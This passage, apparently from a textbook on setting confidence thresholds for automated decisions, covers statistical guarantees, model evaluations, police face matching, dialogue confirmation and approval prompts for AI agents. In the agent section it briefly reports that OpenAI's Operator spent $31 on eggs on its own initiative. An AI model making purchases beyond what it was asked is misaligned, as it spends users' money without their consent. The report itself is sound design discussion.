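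Because the thresholds are tested in a fixed order, running more tests doesn't increase the chance of choosing a bad one by luck, as it usually would. The designer can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however long the list is. The guarantee covers the choice of threshold, so up to one team in 20 that follows the method may still get a threshold whose error rate is above the promised limit.

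### A lower bound from a Beta posterior

The other repair treats the selective accuracy as unknown and gives it a posterior distribution. Before seeing any data, the designer assumes that every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After *c* right answers in *n* accepted cases, Bayes' rule gives a Beta distribution with parameters *c* + 1 and *n* − *c* + 1. Its height at θ is proportional to θ^c × (1 − θ)^(n − c), the probability of exactly these results if the true accuracy were θ.

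The designer then finds the lower bound, the accuracy that the true figure exceeds with 95% probability. For the 90% threshold, with 485 right answers out of 500, the bound is about 95.4%, so the threshold qualifies. The 80% threshold doesn't qualify, because its true accuracy is more likely than not to be below 95%.

Brom and Weigang show that the Beta calculation gives the same result as the binomial test in Learn then Test with one correct answer added to the sample. The more important difference is the order of the search. The Beta rule they tested examines every threshold and keeps the lowest that qualifies, even if a higher one has failed. This allows more automatic decisions, but it also gives thresholds more chances to qualify by luck, so the rule lacks the guarantee that Learn then Test has. A designer can run both searches on the same sample and treat much higher coverage from the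 Beta rule as a warning that its threshold may have qualified by luck.

### How many labels a promise needs

The Beta posterior also gives the smallest number of cases that can support a promise. Suppose that all *n* accepted cases are right. The probability that the true accuracy is below a target α is then α^(n + 1). This has to be at most 5%, so

α^(n + 1) ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and remembering that the logarithm of α is negative, gives

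n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln α − 1

For α = 95%, the right-hand side is 57.4, so the designer needs 58 accepted cases without an error. For α = 99%, the designer needs 298. Learn then Test requires one more case at both levels because it lacks the extra right answer. If one accepted case is an error, the designer needs 92 cases instead of 58 for α = 95%.

These counts include only accepted cases. If a threshold accepts 30% of messages, getting 58 accepted ones takes about 190 labelled messages, and getting 298 takes about 1,000. In Brom and Weigang's experiments with 250 labelled cases and a target of 99%, neither method produced a threshold. The naive rule, which takes the lowest threshold that meets the target in the sample, did produce thresholds, but they missed the target outside the sample in 50% to 65% of trials.

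The same arithmetic limits the use of a separate threshold for each possible answer. In one of Brom and Weigang's tests, the model chose among 59 purposes, each with about 17 labelled cases. Separate naive thresholds missed a 99% target in 34% to 85% of trials, while the Beta rule approved no thresholds at that target.

### Brom and Weigang's 190 evaluations

Brom and Weigang tested the typed decision models Jev and Laya, mostly on short requests to a digital assistant, each paired with one right purpose and four wrong ones. In the main test, they treated 2,000 requests as the whole population, drew 1,000 at random with replacement, chose a threshold from this sample, and checked it against all 2,000. They repeated this up to 10,000 times for each combination of model, data and target. A rule for choosing thresholds failed to meet its guarantee in an evaluation if more than 5% of the samples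 gave a threshold whose accuracy was too low, and the excess over 5% was larger than chance in the simulation could explain.

The naive rule violated the guarantee in 147 of 190 such evaluations, and Learn then Test violated it in none. The Beta rule met the guarantee in 183, six were undecided, and in the remaining one it failed for 5.5% of samples. The table shows the average number of automatic decisions per 1,000 cases, with the average share of samples that led to a violation in brackets.

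| Model | Naive rule | Beta rule | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 659 (29%) | 494 (1.5%) | 478 (1.2%) |
| Laya as released | 277 (48%) | 162 (2.7%) | 89 (1.0%) |
| Laya with further training | 737 (32%) | 686 (2.4%) | 652 (1.7%) |

The safety margin reduces automatic decisions most for the weakest model, but it can also reduce Jev's sharply when the target is high. With a 99% target on Portuguese requests, Learn then Test reduced Jev's automatic decisions from 848 to 338 per 1,000. One reason is that about three quarters of Jev's answers have a probability of 1.00 after rounding, so no threshold can separate the best of these from the rest.

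The margin is worth having if a wrong decision does more harm than the extra reviews needed to prevent it. For Laya with further training, the Beta rule sent about 14 extra cases to a person for each wrong decision it prevented. For Jev, it sent 78 to 92.

The guarantee of Learn then Test holds only if later cases come from the same mix as the sample, and even a small change can break it. Brom and Weigang tried the thresholds on about 3,000 further requests in each language from the same collection. With both methods, the promise held in four of six cases and failed in two. In one of those two, Laya's overall accuracy was 96.5% instead of 97.5%, and a 99% promise failed for 30% of samples even with Learn then Test. Laya's training data contained near-copies of some original requests, which may explain part of the drop.

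Brom and Weigang did not preregister the 190-evaluation comparison. They wrote down their analyses of new requests, languages and typing errors before running them, but still class them as exploratory. The only result in this section with a preregistered criterion for success is about a method for retraining a model when its data change.

### Other languages, typing errors and harder subjects

The collection contains the same requests in 52 locales, each a language or a regional version of one. Brom and Weigang set a threshold for Jev on American English and applied it to the other 51 locales. A 95% guarantee held in only eight of them. In the other 43, it failed for 31% to 100% of samples.

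Jev's accuracy on the English requests it accepted was 96.2%, only 1.2 points above the promised minimum. Jev met that minimum in every locale where its accuracy dropped by at most 1.1 points and missed it in all the others. Its expected calibration error was between 0.9 and 3.0 points in every locale, including those where it missed the minimum, so a low calibration error did not show that the threshold would still work.

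Labels in each language help, but they don't make up for a weak model. When the researchers set Laya's threshold separately for each locale, the released version met the 95% target in 3 of 51 locales with the naive rule and in 35 with Learn then Test. However, with Learn then Test it typically decided only 45 of every 1,000 requests.

Ordinary typing errors have a similar effect. The researchers added errors such as missing letters, swapped letters and neighbouring keys, alone or together with lost accents and punctuation. These errors lowered Jev's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, but its 95% guarantee, set on clean text, failed in 9 of 12 conditions, and that of Laya with further training failed in 11 of 12.

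An answer with a high probability can still change when the request contains a typing error. In a separate test, the researchers searched for the typing error that would do the most damage to each request. One such error changed Laya's answer to 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests, even after further training. In English, "open temprature" turned a request about the weather into one to play music. Before the error was added, the typical probability of an answer that changed was 99.99%. Adding typing errors to half of the training examples made Laya more accurate on noisy text and did no detectable harm on clean text. Even so, the sample used to set the threshold should contain typing errors as often as real messages do.

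For some questions, no threshold can deliver the promised accuracy. Brom and Weigang asked the models to rate political claims on a six-level scale of truthfulness from the wording alone. Jev was right on only 9 of its 20 most confident answers, and neither method yielded a threshold for promising 90% or 95% accuracy. When they grouped the six levels into true and false, the models were right on 95% to 97% of their 100 most confident answers. If raising the threshold doesn't achieve the promised accuracy, better information or a less detailed question can therefore help.

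### The same threshold in medicine

*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Jev on 8,742 questions from 15 medical datasets. With a threshold of 90%, Jev decided 40% to 42% of the questions, and 79% to 80% of these answers were right. A hospital that expected 90% accuracy from this threshold would have had about twice as many errors as it expected.

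The researchers also asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each option and rescaled the answers to add up to 100%. With the same threshold, accuracy rose to 90–97%, but coverage fell to 19–25%. Much of the improvement came from accepting fewer answers. When both methods accepted their most confident 25% of answers, the yes/no method was ahead by less than 2.5 points. For another model, D3-27B, the yes/no method made the accepted answers worse.

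Average accuracy over several tasks can hide which tasks the automatically accepted answers come from. With the yes/no method, two datasets on which Jev was already more than 94% accurate supplied 70% to 78% of the accepted answers, and two harder ones supplied none. If the mix of questions changes, the average accuracy will change too, even if Jev's accuracy on each kind stays the same. Even a threshold at the very top of the scale can accept wrong answers. In the usual multiple-choice form, one version of Jev gave a probability of 1 to 1,819 answers, and 102 of them were wrong.

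### When the cases change over time

Drift is a change in the incoming cases or in what their labels mean. To study it, Brom and Weigang built sequences of 9,000 requests in which something changed about halfway through. In one version, five new subject areas appeared. In another, two pairs of purposes swapped labels, as might happen if two departments exchanged duties. In a third, the language changed from Portuguese to English, which did not reduce Laya's accuracy.

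They divided each sequence into windows of 500 requests and required at least 95% selective accuracy in every window. The table gives the share of post-change windows in which Laya's selective accuracy fell below 95%.

| What the operator does | New subjects | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | 96% |
| Retrains when the promise has probably failed | 86% | 93% |
| Retrains every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% |
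| Re-estimates the accuracy of each probability range | 57% | 38% |
| Chooses the threshold again in every window with Learn then Test | 37% | 21% |

To pass Brom and Weigang's preregistered test, the method in the second row had to cost less than its best rival in at least two of the three kinds of change. It failed, because it cost less only for the harmless change of language. It reacted late, typically retraining for the first time about 1,900 requests after the new subjects appeared and 2,800 after the labels were swapped.

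Choosing the threshold again in every window met the target most often of the methods in the table, but this comparison was exploratory. The method also required people to label 302 requests per 1,000 after new subjects appeared and 572 when labels were swapped, compared with 110 and 133 for the preregistered method. Re-estimating the accuracy of each range did much better when it gave less weight to old labels, with 26% and 22% of windows below the target.

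Even the best of these methods missed the promised level in more than a fifth of the windows. A new threshold can stop a program from deciding cases it can no longer decide reliably, but setting one requires labels that people have already supplied. A team that promises customers 95% every month therefore needs a plan for the months when its program misses that level, such as sending all cases to people until the program passes a new check.

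### Outcomes that nobody sees

Checking a threshold requires data on outcomes, and the program's decisions affect which outcomes anyone sees. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. If its model wrongly refuses a whole group of reliable customers, the repayment records will not show the mistake. Data on accepted loans can show that the threshold is too low, but they provide little evidence about whether it is too high.

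The email assistant has the same problem. When it sends an invitation, the user may cancel it, and when it asks, the user answers. But when it does nothing, nobody records whether the user wanted an appointment, so the number of missed appointments could double without changing any figure the designers see.

In other systems, the accepted cases are the ones that lack labels. The message-forwarding program gets a label whenever the clerk handles a doubtful message, but a department that receives the wrong message may just delete it. The clerk's labels come from the hardest messages, so using them to estimate the accuracy of the automatic decisions would give far too low a figure.

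The remedy is to check a random sample of each group, whatever the program's probability. In the earlier example, the email assistant does nothing about 700 of every 1,000 messages, and 28 of those 700 call for an appointment. If it asked users about a random 5% of the 700, it would add 35 questions, or 35 minutes of users' time. Over 10,000 messages, it would find about 14 missed appointments in 350 answers. Each answer represents 20 messages, so the estimated total is 280 missed appointments. If the true number doubled, the sample would contain about 28, enough for the designers to notice.

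In their experiment, Brom and Weigang checked a random 5% of the decisions that the program took by itself. This gave about 25 labels per window, a small sample for guaranteeing an error rate. It takes at least three windows to collect 58 labels, and if one of those labels shows an error, the team must wait for a fourth window. If accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, there would still be more than a one-in-four chance of finding at most one error in 25 checks. Teams that need to notice a fall quickly have to check more cases.

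Some checks are expensive. The bank can learn about the applicants it refuses only by lending to a few of them, and it will lose money on some of those loans. It could limit them to small amounts, or to applicants just below the threshold, but then it learns nothing about the applicants it leaves out.

### A threshold that UK police raised and then lowered

British police use face matching to identify people in still images, for example from security cameras. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. The software returns the most similar faces, which a trained operator and an investigating officer must then check.

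Each comparison produces a similarity score between 0 and 1, and a threshold removes candidates that score below it. In tests for the Home Office, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured how often a search finds the right person when that person is in the database, and how often it returns somebody else when that person is absent. The false match rates refer to the person in the search image.

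| Threshold | Right person found | False matches: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were about 100 times as common for Black women as for white women, whose rate was 0.1%. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so the figure for all Black people hides most of the difference. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches in the test but revealed a gap in missed matches. The software then found 98% of the Asian people in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

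Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, or from roughly 14,000 to 3,500 a month at the Home Office's rate of searches. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

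The fall from 56% to 14% includes both right and wrong matches, so it doesn't measure how much useful information the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the right matches. Either many of the matches that disappeared were wrong, or real images score lower than the good-quality photographs in the test, so the higher threshold removed many right matches too. Running a random sample of searches at both thresholds and following up every result would help show which explanation is right.

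Feedback is selective here as well. Wilding and Boffey report that forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says it had only just heard about the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

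A similarity score measures how closely two faces match under one algorithm, so a score of 0.80 does not mean an 80% probability that two photographs show the same person. Computer Weekly reported that an earlier test of a different algorithm, NEC's, found no significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.6, but the National Physical Laboratory warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable.

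To get a posterior probability, the police would also need a prior, the chance that the person they are looking for is in the database. The next table gives the probability that a search has found the right person when it returns a match. It uses the test results for a threshold of 0.80 and two assumed priors.

| Person in the search image | Half are in the database | One in 20 is in the database |
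|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 97% | 66% |
| White person | over 99% | 99% |
| Black woman | 91% | 35% |

The same score can therefore justify very different levels of confidence. The real probabilities may be lower than these, because the police database is about 100 times as large as the test database and gives each search more chances to find a stranger who looks similar.

The Home Office relies on human checks to catch false matches, and says officers must treat a match as intelligence and look for other evidence. However, Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), summarizing a Guardian report, says inspectors found that some investigators did not know this rule and some had acted on matches without enough further checks. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced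 new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

When Wilding and Boffey asked which threshold the police were using, the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say. The Home Office says that at the police's setting the software finds more than 99% of the people who are in the database. In the laboratory's table, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false match rates differ most between groups. The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm that, in its tests, had settings with no significant differences between groups. The new algorithm's scores may be on a different scale, so the police can't simply keep the old threshold.

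## Turning probability ranges into interface behaviour

Designers who have chosen their thresholds still have to decide what the user sees in each range of probabilities. So far, the email assistant could do nothing, ask a question or send the invitations. There are gentler options between these, and each one changes how bad some mistake would be, which moves a threshold.

### From silence to silent action

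Doing nothing is the best choice at low probabilities because it does no harm when the user wants nothing. With a little more confidence, the assistant can show a hint, such as a faint underline beneath "Thursday" that opens a filled-in invitation when the user clicks it. The threshold for showing a hint is low because an unwanted one does very little harm. As Mutlu explains in *AI as Design Material*, a lecture for an interaction design course, people who don't want the grey text that Gmail's Smart Compose suggests can just keep typing.

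A short list helps when it is fairly certain that the user wants something but unclear what. Suppose the user wants a meeting, and the probabilities are 50% for two o'clock, 25% for three, 15% for one and 10% for some other time. A yes/no question about two o'clock takes a minute, and half the time the user must also spend four minutes writing to everyone by hand, for an average of 3 minutes. A list of the three times might take 1.2 minutes to read and answer, but it fails only 10% of the time, for an average of 1.6 minutes. The list reduces the harm done when the top guess is wrong, so that guess doesn't need as high a probability.

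Asking for confirmation prevents either mistake but takes the user time to answer. When the probability is above the range for asking, the assistant can act and announce what it did, with an undo button. In the earlier example of such a button, stopping an unwanted invitation took one minute, and missing the notice wasted ten. If one user in nine misses it, a wrong action wastes an average of 2 minutes instead of 10. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the threshold for acting falls from 10/14, or 71%, to 2/6, or 33%. If the assistant can also ask a one-minute question, the threshold for acting without asking falls from 90% to 50%. At 75%, it should now send the invitations and announce them, because this wastes half a minute on average and a question takes a full minute.

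Finally, the program can act silently and let the user undo the action. This saves the user from reading a notice, but fewer people discover a mistake in time, so the threshold is higher. Gmail's spam filter works this way, and Mutlu puts its confidence threshold for moving messages at 99.9%.

The next table compares five of these behaviours, using invented losses in minutes. It assumes that half of users overlook the hint and half overlook a wrong invitation sent silently.

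| Behaviour | Loss if the user wants the appointment | Loss if the user does not | Best when the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 0 | below 5% |
| Show a hint | 2 | 0.1 | 5% to 47% |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 47% to 53% |
| Send, announce and offer undo | 0.1 | 2 | 53% to 97% |
| Send silently, with undo | 0 | 5.5 | above 97% |

Without the hint and the undo button, asking was best at probabilities from 25% to 90%. With them, asking is best in a range of only six percentage points, and there it saves at most three seconds. A team whose assistant asks too many questions may therefore gain more from a better undo button than from a more accurate model.

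One product can use several of these behaviours. In Mutlu's account, Google Maps automatically reroutes around a closed road, offers a faster route when its confidence is lower, and otherwise only shows the traffic.

### How LookOut chose

The email example is based on Horvitz's LookOut, which combined a probability with two thresholds and several kinds of response. Its classifier was a linear support vector machine, which learns a weight for each feature of a text and draws a boundary between two kinds of example. John Platt, after whom Platt scaling is named, developed the training method. The developers added text features chosen for scheduling and trained the classifier on the 500 relevant and 500 irrelevant messages mentioned earlier.

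LookOut worked in two stages. The first compared the probability with the two thresholds to decide whether to wait, ask or act. If LookOut waited, the user could still start it by clicking an icon. If it acted, or the user answered "yes", the second stage searched the text for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

The second stage interpreted dates relative to the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. It also recognized phrases such as "grab lunch" and "later in the week". If it couldn't identify a particular day and time, it displayed the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Horvitz describes this as "doing less" but doing it correctly.

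Suppose that finishing an appointment from the week view takes the user 15 seconds, correcting a wrongly filled-in appointment takes 40 seconds, and a correct one needs no work. If q is the probability that the time is right, filling in the appointment automatically leaves the user with (1 − q) × 40 seconds of work on average, which is less than 15 seconds only when q is above 62.5%. Showing only the week can therefore be the better choice for LookOut even when the user almost certainly wants an appointment.

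Users could set LookOut's two thresholds directly, or enter their own values for the possible outcomes and have it calculate the thresholds. They could also run it in a manual mode, in which a red check mark appeared on the icon whenever LookOut would otherwise have acted. Users could then hover over the icon to see a summary of what LookOut would do before they allowed it to act.

In its most elaborate mode, an animated character spoke to the user and listened for an answer. It waited longer for a reply when the probability was higher, or when the user said something like "hmmm". If no reply came, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

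LookOut also timed its offers by the length of the message. The delay users preferred followed an S-shaped curve, so it changed little for very short or very long messages. LookOut had a default curve based on data from several users, but it could also fit a curve to an individual user or wait a fixed time.

LookOut also kept learning from use. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, it stored that message as relevant. This gave it some evidence about missed actions, which the email assistant in the previous section lacked. The evidence was incomplete, because a user who wanted an appointment might not have bothered to make one.

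In his paper, Horvitz describes a design and explains his reasoning. He reports no controlled test of the thresholds, so the paper is not evidence that they saved users time or that people preferred them to simpler rules. Horvitz demonstrated LookOut in a national television commercial in 1998, but according to Mutlu it never became a product.

### Confirmation in spoken dialogue

Better measurements come from telephone systems, because their designers had to deal with frequent speech recognition errors. Suppose a caller wants a room at ten o'clock. With explicit confirmation, the system asks whether the caller said ten. With implicit confirmation, it includes the time in its next question: "Starting at ten, until what time?" With rejection, it discards the recognition result and usually asks again. Explicit confirmation is a question of the kind already discussed, and implicit confirmation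 is a way to act and announce.

Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, studied RoomLine, a system for booking conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. In the main experiment, 46 people made 449 calls. RoomLine rejected input with a confidence score below 0.3, confirmed it explicitly from 0.3 to 0.5, confirmed it implicitly from 0.5 to 0.8, and accepted it above 0.8. With a probability of 20%, it bypassed the thresholds for accepting and confirming and picked one of those actions at random, so that Bohus could observe actions at scores where RoomLine would not normally have used them.

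Callers failed to correct 10% of wrong explicit confirmations (29 of 279) and 52% of wrong implicit ones (118 of 229). They did correct 49 of those 118 errors later in the call, and nearly all of the 49 would have prevented a correct booking. Callers mostly ignored mistakes that didn't matter, such as an unnecessary request for a whiteboard. Only 14 errors that mattered were never corrected.

*Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts) cites earlier research suggesting that corrections are also missed because people become confused about how to respond when a system presents wrong information as if it were correct.

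Silence after an implicit confirmation is therefore weak evidence that the value is right. RoomLine's original rules raised the confidence score to 0.95 unless the caller said something like "no" or gave a new value. But 554 implicit confirmations were correct and callers failed to correct another 118 that were wrong, so at most about 82% of the uncorrected values were right.

Bohus replaced these rules with a model that learned from data how to combine successive answers. In one of his examples, the system detects "Boston" as the departure city, assigns it a probability of 23% and asks the caller to confirm it. The recognizer detects "Austin" and "Aspen" in the reply, and the probabilities become 42% for Aspen, 23% for Austin and 10% for Boston. The system then mentions Aspen while asking for the destination. The caller names a destination without objecting, which raises the probability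 of Aspen to 68%.

He compared the two versions in a separate experiment with 40 people, none native speakers of North American English, and excluded one who had misunderstood most of the tasks. The new version completed 81.3% of tasks and the old one 73.7%. This difference could be due to chance, but the improvement was statistically significant after he adjusted for how well the recognizer understood each caller. With 30% of words misrecognized, the expected success rate was 78% for the new version and 64% for the old one. This supports keeping probabilities from one answer to the next, although the experiment didn't test the confirmation thresholds.

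### Estimating the costs from conversations

Designers of telephone systems rarely know how much harm a misunderstanding does. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, proposed estimating this from recorded calls. In his thesis, Bohus calculated the average number of right and wrong pieces of information that RoomLine accepted per turn in each call, then measured how these averages related to the call's success. The table gives his estimates in units of the log-odds of success. The third column of figures is W/(W + M), calculated from those estimates.

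| Question the system had asked | Gain from a right value | Loss from a wrong value | Implied probability threshold | Best threshold on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, such as "How may I help you?" | 0.58 | 0.37 | 39% | 0 |
| Yes/no | 3.39 | 0.62 | 15% | 0 |
| Any other, such as the starting time | 2.53 | 3.56 | 58% | 0.61 |

A threshold of 0 means that RoomLine should never reject an answer because of a low score. For open questions, this threshold differs from the implied 39% because the scores were poorly calibrated. RoomLine gave long answers low scores even when it had understood them. With its original threshold of 0.3, it wrongly rejected 17.4% of answers to open questions, compared with about 2% elsewhere.

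Bohus calculated that the new thresholds would raise the success rate from 82.8% to 87.2%, but he didn't test them on callers. The losses from wrong values in the first two rows are also very uncertain, because their standard errors are larger than the estimates.

Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, extended the method to both kinds of confirmation by measuring every cost in syllables. His data came from 16 people using a system that guided pedestrians through a virtual city and located them from what they said they could see. The total number of syllables spoken was the best predictor of user satisfaction.

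A misunderstood landmark could force the system to start locating the user again, which took 97 syllables on average. A misunderstood destination added about 262 syllables. Explicit and implicit confirmations took only a few syllables, but they often failed. Users left 33% of correct explicit confirmations unconfirmed and 82% of wrong implicit ones uncorrected. Skantze suggests that the system's short phrases, such as "A red building?", lacked the right intonation and were unfamiliar to users. The next table shows the probability ranges that follow from his figures.

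| What the system thinks it heard | Reject | Confirm explicitly | Confirm implicitly | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can see a mailbox" | below 11% | 11% to 76% | 76% to 83% | above 83% |
| "I can see a two storey building" | below 71% | never | never | above 71% |
| "I want to go to an ATM" | below 47% | 47% to 96% | never | above 96% |

A mention of a mailbox rules out about 78% of the places where the user might be, so it is useful if right and harmful if wrong. A mention of a two-storey building rules out only about 12%, so even a short question about it isn't worth asking. Implicit confirmation is rarely the best choice because it catches so few mistakes. Skantze did not test a system with these thresholds, and he notes that using them would change the conversations from which he estimated the costs, so designers would have to repeat the estimate.

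Commercial systems use simpler versions. Genesys' *Set bot confidence thresholds* describes one threshold below which a customer-service bot asks for confirmation and another for rejection. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation* advises designers to confirm related items together, because unnecessary confirmations can double the length of a call. Suppose a question about one item takes 5 seconds, a question about three takes 8, and finding out which of the three is wrong takes another 10. If each item is independently 90% likely to be right, confirming all three together takes 10.7 seconds on average, compared with 15 for three separate questions. At 60% each, confirming them together takes 15.8 seconds, which is slower than asking separately.

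### Documents that go to a reviewer

Software that extracts data from forms and invoices can ask an employee instead of the user. *From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026) describes Microsoft's Azure Content Understanding, which gives each extracted field a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score comes from a separate model because language models tend to be overconfident about their own answers. A company can accept high-scoring fields and send the others to a reviewer. It can also treat each field differently, since a wrong invoice total usually does more harm than a misspelled street.

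At one large insurer, the system reduced human reviewers' work by nearly 50% compared with earlier solutions. Filcik attributes this to checking the scores against the insurer's own kinds of documents, not to a single ideal threshold. Microsoft reported this figure itself, and less reviewing is an improvement only if the unreviewed fields are accurate enough.

The system also links each value to its place in the document. This makes review quicker, which raises the threshold for accepting a field automatically. If an error wastes ten minutes and a review takes one, under Chow's rule the system accepts a field when its probability of being correct is above 90%. If the link cuts the review to 20 seconds, the threshold rises to about 97%, so reviewers should see more fields.

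### Unclear goals and grave actions

AI agents that operate other software also stop to ask. In July 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent, which could use websites on a virtual computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* promised that the agent would request permission before "actions of consequence". According to AARP, an American organization for older people, these included making a purchase and sending an email. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, had spent $31 on a dozen eggs on its own initiative. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* says that the agent paused "for clarification or confirmation" and that ChatGPT Work has since replaced it.

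A program should ask the user to clarify a request when the goal is unclear, and to confirm an action when a mistake would be serious, even if the goal is almost certain.

| | Minor action | Grave action |
|---|---|---|
| Goal clear | Act | Show the exact action and ask for approval |
| Goal unclear | Show a hint, or act with undo | Find out the goal, then ask for approval |

A clarifying question should offer the likely alternatives, such as this Thursday or next Thursday. A request for approval should show what the program is about to do, including the recipient or the amount. Approval also gives the program permission to act, which a high probability alone does not.

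The formula for the upper threshold, 1 − Q/W, explains why many products always ask, without using a probability, before serious actions. If a question costs the user €0.50 in time (Q) and a wrong purchase loses €500 (W), the program should buy without asking only above 99.9%. By the calculation in the previous section, supporting that figure would take about 3,000 accepted cases with no errors, so it is simpler always to ask.

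Bluehost's *AI Agent Permissions & Approval Prompts* gives a rule for when an agent should ask for approval. The agent can read and draft without asking, but should ask before spending money or deleting data, and usually before sending a message. In general, it can do whatever is easy to undo. The rule is based only on how bad a mistake would be, not how likely one is, so the agent may ask about an email that the user dictated word for word. The rule also treats a €2 purchase like a €2,000 one.

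Users and companies can often adjust these rules. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says actions that can change data require human approval by default, but an agent's author can configure this. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings for when ChatGPT may read from or act in a connected account. Such settings depend on the kind of action and don't resolve unclear goals. For example, an assistant with permission to send invitations still needs to ask which Thursday the sender means.

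Some actions may be too risky even with the user's approval. AARP reports that OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse bank transfers. Suppose a wrong transfer does as much harm as losing 5,000 minutes, making a transfer by hand takes five minutes, and users mistakenly approve 5% of the wrong transfers they are asked about. If p is the probability that the transfer is right, asking a one-minute question has an expected loss of 1 + 0.05 × 5,000 × (1 − p) minutes, while refusing has an expected loss of 5p minutes. Refusing is better unless p exceeds about 98.4%.

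### When to check a long task

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and an early mistake can spoil every step after it. Horvitz's method deals with single decisions. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to sequences of steps. The paper's model places checks to minimize expected total time, including the time for finding a mistake, correcting it and redoing the steps that followed.

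Suppose a task has 30 steps of half a minute each, and a mistake is equally likely at any step. If one step goes wrong, a single check at the end means redoing about 15 steps on average. Checking after every ten steps reduces this to about five, which saves 5 minutes. If the two extra checks take half a minute each, they are worthwhile when the chance of a mistake somewhere in the task is above 20%.

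In an experiment with 48 participants, Zhou and colleagues compared their method, which uses intermediate checks, with a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.5% less time with the intermediate checks, and 39 participants preferred them. The study drew on tests in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 typically completed only 30% to 60% of long tasks. Agents are now much more reliable, so fewer checks are probably best, except before irreversible actions.

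### Separate thresholds for on and off

A probability often changes while the user is looking at the screen. Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to show a scheduling panel beside a reply, and its probability moves through 45%, 52%, 48%, 55%, 49%, 61%, 52%, 47%, 41% and 38% as the user types. With a single threshold of 50%, the panel appears or disappears six times. If the assistant shows it above 60% and hides it only below 40%, the panel appears once and disappears once. Engineers call this use of two thresholds hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

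```
if not shown and p > 0.60:
    show_panel()
    shown = True
elif shown and p < 0.40:
    hide_panel()
    shown = False
```

The distance between the two thresholds can also be calculated from wasted time. Suppose an unnecessary panel and a missing one each waste 6 seconds, and every change on the screen distracts the user for 1.2 seconds. If p is the probability that the user needs the panel, the difference in average time wasted between showing and hiding it is (6 + 6) seconds times the distance from p to 50%. This difference exceeds 1.2 seconds only when p is more than ten percentage points from 50%, which gives thresholds of 60% for showing the panel and 40% for hiding it.

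Between the thresholds, the panel stays shown or hidden, as it was before. Two users may therefore see different screens at the same probability of 50%, so the log should record whether the panel was already showing. This hysteresis is useful only for states the program can reverse. If the probability falls after the assistant has sent an invitation, hiding the notice doesn't recall the invitation.

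### Making "no" as easy as "yes"

One of Horvitz's principles is that users should have natural ways to reject an offer. LookOut recognised "yes", "sure" and "do it" as acceptance, and "no", "nah", "not now" and "go away" as refusal. If the user refused or closed the message, the character nodded and left.

An easy "no" saves time for users who don't want the appointment. In an earlier example, a question took half a minute when the user wanted the appointment and two minutes when they didn't, so asking was worthwhile when the probability that they wanted it was between 36% and 94%. If "no" also takes half a minute, the range becomes 12.5% to 95%. The assistant can then ask about many appointments that it would otherwise miss.

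Making "no" easy to find also makes a "yes" more informative. Suppose the probability that a user wants the appointment is 50%, and 99% of users who want it click "yes". If 2% of the others also click "yes" by mistake, a "yes" raises the probability to 98%. If "no" is hidden in a menu and 30% of the others click "yes" to get rid of the question, a "yes" raises it to only 77%. A program that later learns from these answers will also learn from the false ones.

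Silence may mean different things. An email user who ignores a question is probably busy, so the assistant should do nothing. An Apple Watch that detects a fall asks whether the wearer is all right and, in Mutlu's description, calls the emergency services after 60 seconds without an answer. Someone who is unconscious can't answer, so silence is evidence of a serious injury. Missing a serious fall is much worse than making a needless call, so the watch's threshold should be low, although Mutlu describes it as high. If a missed fall is 99 times as bad, the watch should call whenever the probability of a serious fall is above 1%.

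A user who answers "Not now" means that the moment is wrong, which is little evidence about whether they want the appointment. The assistant should keep its estimate at 75% and ask again later, before somebody else takes the Thursday slot.

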